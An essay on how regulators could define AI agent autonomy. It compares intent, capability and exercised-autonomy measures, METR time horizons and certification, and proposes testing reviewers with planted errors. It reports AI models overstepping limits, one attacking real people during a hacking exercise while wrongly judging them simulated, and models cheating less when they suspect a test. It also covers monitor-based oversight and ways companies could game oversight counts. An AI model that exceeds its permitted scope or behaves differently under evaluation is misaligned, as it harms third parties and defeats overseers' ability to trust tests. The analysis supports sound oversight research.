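The opposing view is that delegating to a reliable system is usually sensible, provided that people do it openly. Lifts once had attendants who decided when to stop and when to close the doors, and few passengers would want them back. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action an agent takes would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such rules. Still, its staff got better results on hard tasks while intervening less, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that reflexive approvals don't protect anyone.

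A lift, however, does one thing, and inspectors know how it fails. Users of a coding agent mostly judge its reliability from their own experience, so the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance applies here. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied how NASA came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but as shuttles kept returning safely, engineers gradually treated it as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

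In 1982 NASA moved the joint to a more alarming category, for parts without a dependable backup, so the label did not hide the problem. NASA later placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but it waived the constraint for one flight after another until waivers were routine and the accurate label did little good.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, warning that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. An individual user can make the same mistake. Suppose a programmer has run 750 sessions without a serious failure and turns off approvals. If sessions are independent and equally risky, that record is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a serious failure in one of every 250 sessions, or one every 50 days at five sessions a day. The calculation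 also assumes that the programmer would have noticed a failure, but people often miss defects that pass the available checks.

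## What would a stable, behaviour-based definition for AI agents measure?

When a programmer turns off approvals after 750 uneventful sessions, the agent makes more of the decisions, but the product keeps its name and its maker's description stays true. A behaviour-based definition would reflect this change because it would classify the agent by what the agent and the programmer do. It would be stable if it gave the same conduct the same classification every year. An agent would change class if it began to act alone more often, but not if it only got better at its work.

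### Intent, capability and use

| Basis of the definition | Does it stay fixed as systems improve? | Is it hard to game? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | Yes, but it misses changes in use | No, because the maker writes the description | They can read the description but can't confirm the intention |
| Capability | No, because better models climb and outgrow the tests | Partly; a promise can't lower the class, but a weak test can | Yes, if they have access to the model |
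| Exercised autonomy | Yes, if the list of counted actions stays the same | Partly; reviewers can click without reading | Only with the operator's records |

Design intent is the only one of these that can be known for certain before an agent is deployed, which helps users who need to know their duties. But the agent's behaviour can differ greatly from that intent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise's purpose and the model's permission covered only the simulated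 network, so an inspector could not have learned about those nine runs from the paperwork.

A capability definition, like the Geneva wording on weapons, would not depend on the paperwork. Lassiter and Bent also define an agent's autonomy this way, as its capacity to operate without external guidance. This makes sense for a weapon, because a single use of a rarely used mode can kill, but it works less well for office software. The same few models run most agents, so when those models improve, nearly every agent becomes able to work alone, including those that still ask before each step. The definition would then cover nearly every product and wouldn't help a regulator choose which ones to inspect.

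Exercised autonomy distinguishes those products, and the EU's Court of Justice used a similar measure in SCHUFA when it looked at how lenders treat a score. But a new agent has no record of use, and the same agent may have very different records with different customers. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. A rule could follow the same order. It could start with the maker's description and a test, then replace both with each customer's records once there are enough.

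### ALFUS and code inspection

In the 2000s, the US standards institute NIST tried to grade autonomy with a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It grades a system by how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment is. A robot that crosses a battlefield alone is as independent as one that crosses an empty car park alone, but it ranks higher overall.

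For a coding agent, the mission might be to repair a booking system, and the environment either the live server or a sealed copy. Much of what could go wrong depends on those two dimensions. But only the third, human independence, concerns who decides, and a company that adds up the three scores could offset a rise in independence by giving the agent easier work. The top of the scale also depends partly on intent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) cites NIST guidance under which a system is fully autonomous if people expect it to do its job alone, within set limits.

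Cihon and colleagues assessed agents by reading their code, because they wanted a measure that would work on thousands of agents without the cost and danger of running them. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools and to each other. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how easily a user can see what it is doing. Most scores come from particular settings. On consulting a person, for example, an agent scores low for autonomy if its human input setting is "always" and high if it is "never".

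Of the ten applications, eight scored high on actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven scored high on human involvement because at least their working agents never consulted anyone. None scored high on observability, because all kept logs or showed the user something. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which suggests a regulator could affect many products at once by influencing the defaults.

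The three raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, the attribute that matters most to anyone worried about damage, but the raters disagreed less than this suggests. Eight of the ten items received the same final score, so raters would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. If the raters' individual scores were also split eight to two, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time, which would still leave a lot of room for argument over a legal category.

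The larger difficulty is that a setting doesn't determine how an agent behaves. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult a person can carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent that talks to the user may run several others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Inspecting code takes little effort and can help evaluators find agents that could act without human involvement and choose which ones to examine more closely.

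### Certificates that expire when the agent changes

Feng and colleagues, who define five levels by the user's role, propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier, which might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

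A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer must apply again. A small change could get a faster review. This is a clear improvement on the driving levels, which the maker assigns and which can stay the same after a software update. It also covers planned updates that might escape reassessment under the EU's AI Act.

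But the certificates don't expire when users' behaviour changes. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users did, and a single certificate would have covered both groups. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose user is an approver. They have not yet tried the certificates, so it is unknown how often developers would have to renew them. Certification might delay companies that update their agents every week for much of the year.

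### What a time horizon measures

The best-known number in discussions of agent autonomy is the time horizon published by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, has agents attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

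P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance at a 40-hour task and an 80% chance at a 10-hour one. A rule with a threshold of "one working day" would therefore have to state the reliability it meant.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a regulator set a threshold at four times today's length, models would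 pass it in a little over seven months, possibly before the rule came into force.

The tests also become too easy as models improve. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found that even the new set had relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the November update added much longer tasks. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

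METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, and METR warns that it is not the length of time the agent can act by itself. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that settles 10,000 small insurance claims without anyone checking needs a horizon of only a few minutes, yet it has taken over 10,000 decisions from people.

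The horizon is also based mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November update included work that needs more judgement, and the models did much worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. A company could still let an agent make decisions that need judgement, and the agent's poor score would not show that the company had done so.

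### Same label, fewer decisions

Suppose a company's payments agent takes 1,000 consequential actions in January. People review 400 of them and change 40. By June the agent takes 10,000 such actions a month, and the same staff still review 400 but change only 4. The company accurately describes it as an "assistant with human review" in both months.

The fall from 40 changes to 4 could mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped noticing them. To find out, a tester can add deliberate errors to the review queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In this example, the reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors in January and 20 of 50 in June. The other figures in the table exclude the planted errors.

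| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | 400 (40%) | 400 (4%) |
| Changed by a person | 40 (4%) | 4 (0.04%) |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Estimated share of actions that are wrong | 11.1% | 2.5% |
| Estimated wrong actions that take effect | 71 | 246 |
| Chance that a person stops a wrong action | 36% | 1.6% |

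The last three rows are calculated from the number of corrections and the share of errors reviewers caught. In January, reviewers made 40 corrections and caught 90% of errors, so the 400 actions they reviewed contained about 44 errors (40 ÷ 0.9), or 11.1%. In June, they made 4 corrections and caught 40% of errors, so the 400 actions they reviewed contained 10 errors, or 2.5%. If the reviewed actions are a random sample of all actions, there were about 111 errors in January, of which 71 went uncorrected, and 250 in June, of which 246 went uncorrected.

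So the agent has become more than four times as reliable, and the reviewers have become much worse at catching its remaining errors. Any one payment is less likely to go wrong than in January, but the company makes more than three times as many mistakes a month. People also make almost none of the decisions now. Without the planted errors, a manager would have seen corrections fall from 10% of reviewed actions to 1% and concluded that the agent had improved tenfold.

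These estimates are rough. With 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate in June could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, which is still clearly below January's range of 79% to 96%. With only four corrections, we can get only a general idea of the error rate. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A tester would have to work to make them so, for example by copying the agent's past mistakes.

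### A sample definition

The draft below turns those measurements into a category that a regulator or a large customer could use. Its percentages and deadlines are arbitrary, and a regulator would want to try several values before choosing.

1. An action counts if it moves money, sends information outside the organisation, deletes or overwrites a record that other people rely on, changes who or what has access to a system, or settles a person's application, claim or job. A change that the agent makes to its own instructions or permissions always counts. Several payments or messages that serve one purpose count together.
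2. An action is reversible only if the operator has shown in a drill within the past year that it can restore the earlier state before anyone suffers a loss.
3. A person reviews an action if they have the authority to decide it, see that particular action, can check it against a source other than the agent, and can refuse it. They must do so before an irreversible action takes effect, or while there is still time to undo a reversible one.
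4. The time available must be at least as long as nine out of ten trained reviewers needed, in trials, to find and stop an error of that kind.
5. Every three months, an outside tester plants errors among the agent's proposed actions, before any selection for review, and blocks them from taking effect. The agent is "person-decided" if people stop at least 90% of them, "shared" if they stop 10% to 90%, and "agent-decided" if they stop fewer than 10%. The tester reports irreversible actions separately and also counts the sound actions that reviewers wrongly refuse.
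6. Anyone who revises this wording must apply the old and new versions to the same twelve months of records and publish both results. If an agent moves to a class with lighter duties only because the words changed, its old duties continue for a year.

The payments agent would be classed as "shared" in January, at 36%, and "agent-decided" in June, at 1.6%, although its maker's description stayed the same. A better model wouldn't change the class by itself, because the tester supplies the errors and the class depends on what people do with them. The company could return to "shared" by hiring reviewers, slowing the agent down or giving its staff better information. It could also accept the stricter class, which might be sensible for an agent that makes few mistakes.

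Under the draft's first clause, a payment counts whichever definition of an AI agent the software meets, so the draft doesn't have to settle what an agent is. Companies differ on that question. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which is about accomplishing tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which is about language models directing their own processes and use of tools.

The third and fourth clauses address failures described earlier. The stranger who approved the reset of Ash's email account had no authority over it, so the approval would not count. A single click approving fifty actions would not count either, unless the reviewer had looked at each one. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide and no independent information would fail both clauses.

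The sixth clause keeps the definition fixed. Suppose that in July the company persuades the regulator to count only payments above $5,000. That removes 9,000 of June's 10,000 actions but leaves all 400 that people reviewed, so the reviewed share returns to its January level of 40%. With the reviewers still catching 40% of errors, the agent becomes "shared" again at 16%, even though no employee or machine has done anything differently. There may be a good case for the higher limit, since small payments do less harm, but the regulator would have to publish the 16% beside the 1.6% and defend the difference.

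### Gaming the count

Companies would try to look good on whatever the tester measured. A reviewer who refuses everything will stop every planted error, so the fifth clause also counts how many sound actions reviewers refuse. A company could put extra staff on review during test week, so the tester should choose the dates and keep them secret. A company might also teach reviewers to recognise planted errors by some quirk, such as an invoice number that no real supplier would use. To prevent that, the tester would have to keep changing the errors, and even then reviewers may learn the tester's habits over several years.

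The list of counted actions is easier to get around. An agent that can't delete a record might mark it "archived" so that nobody finds it again, and the company would say that nothing had been overwritten. Even a behaviour-based definition needs revising, because new kinds of action will keep appearing and somebody will have to decide whether they belong on the list. Comparing the old and new wording reveals those revisions but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

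### Private logs and the cost of reading them

An agent's records may contain medical details, trade secrets and other people's emails. Assigning an agent to a class requires only counts, which a company can publish without revealing any messages. Checking the counts is harder because an outsider has to look at some of the records. They could do this on the company's premises with names removed, although a detailed email can identify its writer without a name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a related approach to testing new models, which starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. This could provide realistic tests before an agent has any record of its own, but someone must still store the conversations and remove the identifying details.

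An auditor could estimate June's reviewed share of 4% to within about one percentage point by checking a random 1,000 of the 10,000 actions. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours, compared with 833 for all of them. This is a lot of work for a small firm, but it is comparable to other tests, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. For small firms and individual programmers, the agents' makers could publish combined figures, as Anthropic has done for its coding agent.

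A sample can be misleading if it is drawn from incomplete records, and companies don't always know which records they have. After Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Although Anthropic had strong reason to search thoroughly, it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found them in August 2026 while gathering files that METR had requested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious.

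### Agents that supervise agents

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent, so under their levels an agent could have an approver with no person involved. The sample definition counts only people, which may seem unfair to a company whose monitor works well.

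Suppose the payments company adds a monitor in June that checks all 10,000 actions and sends the 400 most suspicious to the staff. If those 400 include 200 of the 250 wrong actions, and the staff catch 40% of the wrong actions they review, they stop 80 of the 250. That is 32%, compared with 1.6% when they reviewed a random 400, and it takes no extra work. This improvement counts under the definition because the tester plants errors before the monitor checks the actions. If the monitor instead blocks those 200 actions automatically, the company avoids even more mistakes, but no person decides to block them, so the agent stays in the "agent-decided" class.

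I think that is the right result, as long as the duties attached to the class depend on how many errors get stopped by any means. A class that measures who decides shouldn't also have to measure safety. The company must retest whenever it replaces the monitor, because the new one may send people a different 400. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same errors as the agent, and planted errors will reveal this only if the tester includes that kind.

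### Models that suspect a test

Any definition that relies on tests can be unreliable if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

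A small experiment with Anthropic's models gives similar evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. Still, a certifier whose test included such a line would have judged Fable 5.2 much more favourably than its behaviour without the line warranted.

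Certifiers could measure this by running each test with and without the hint and reporting the gap between the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a small gap "evaluation invariance" and complains that Anthropic has published how often its latest model's awareness of a test shapes its choices, but little about the direction or size of the effect. A small gap means only that the test result can be believed. The model may still behave badly, as Fable 5.1 did when it cheated more than half the time both with and without the hint.

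The sample definition is less exposed to the problem than a certificate is, because its planted errors test the reviewers and everything else comes from real work. But a model can still mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, ran simulated copies of the hacking exercise that went wrong. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The people in the original incident were real, so an auditor who excused actions the model believed were harmless could have excused an attack on them.

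Auditors may also find it harder to use a model's written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues anticipated. The counts in the sample definition should therefore come, where possible, from data kept by the systems the agent acts on, such as the bank's payment records and the mail server's log. These systems record a payment or a message in the same way however the agent interpreted the situation.
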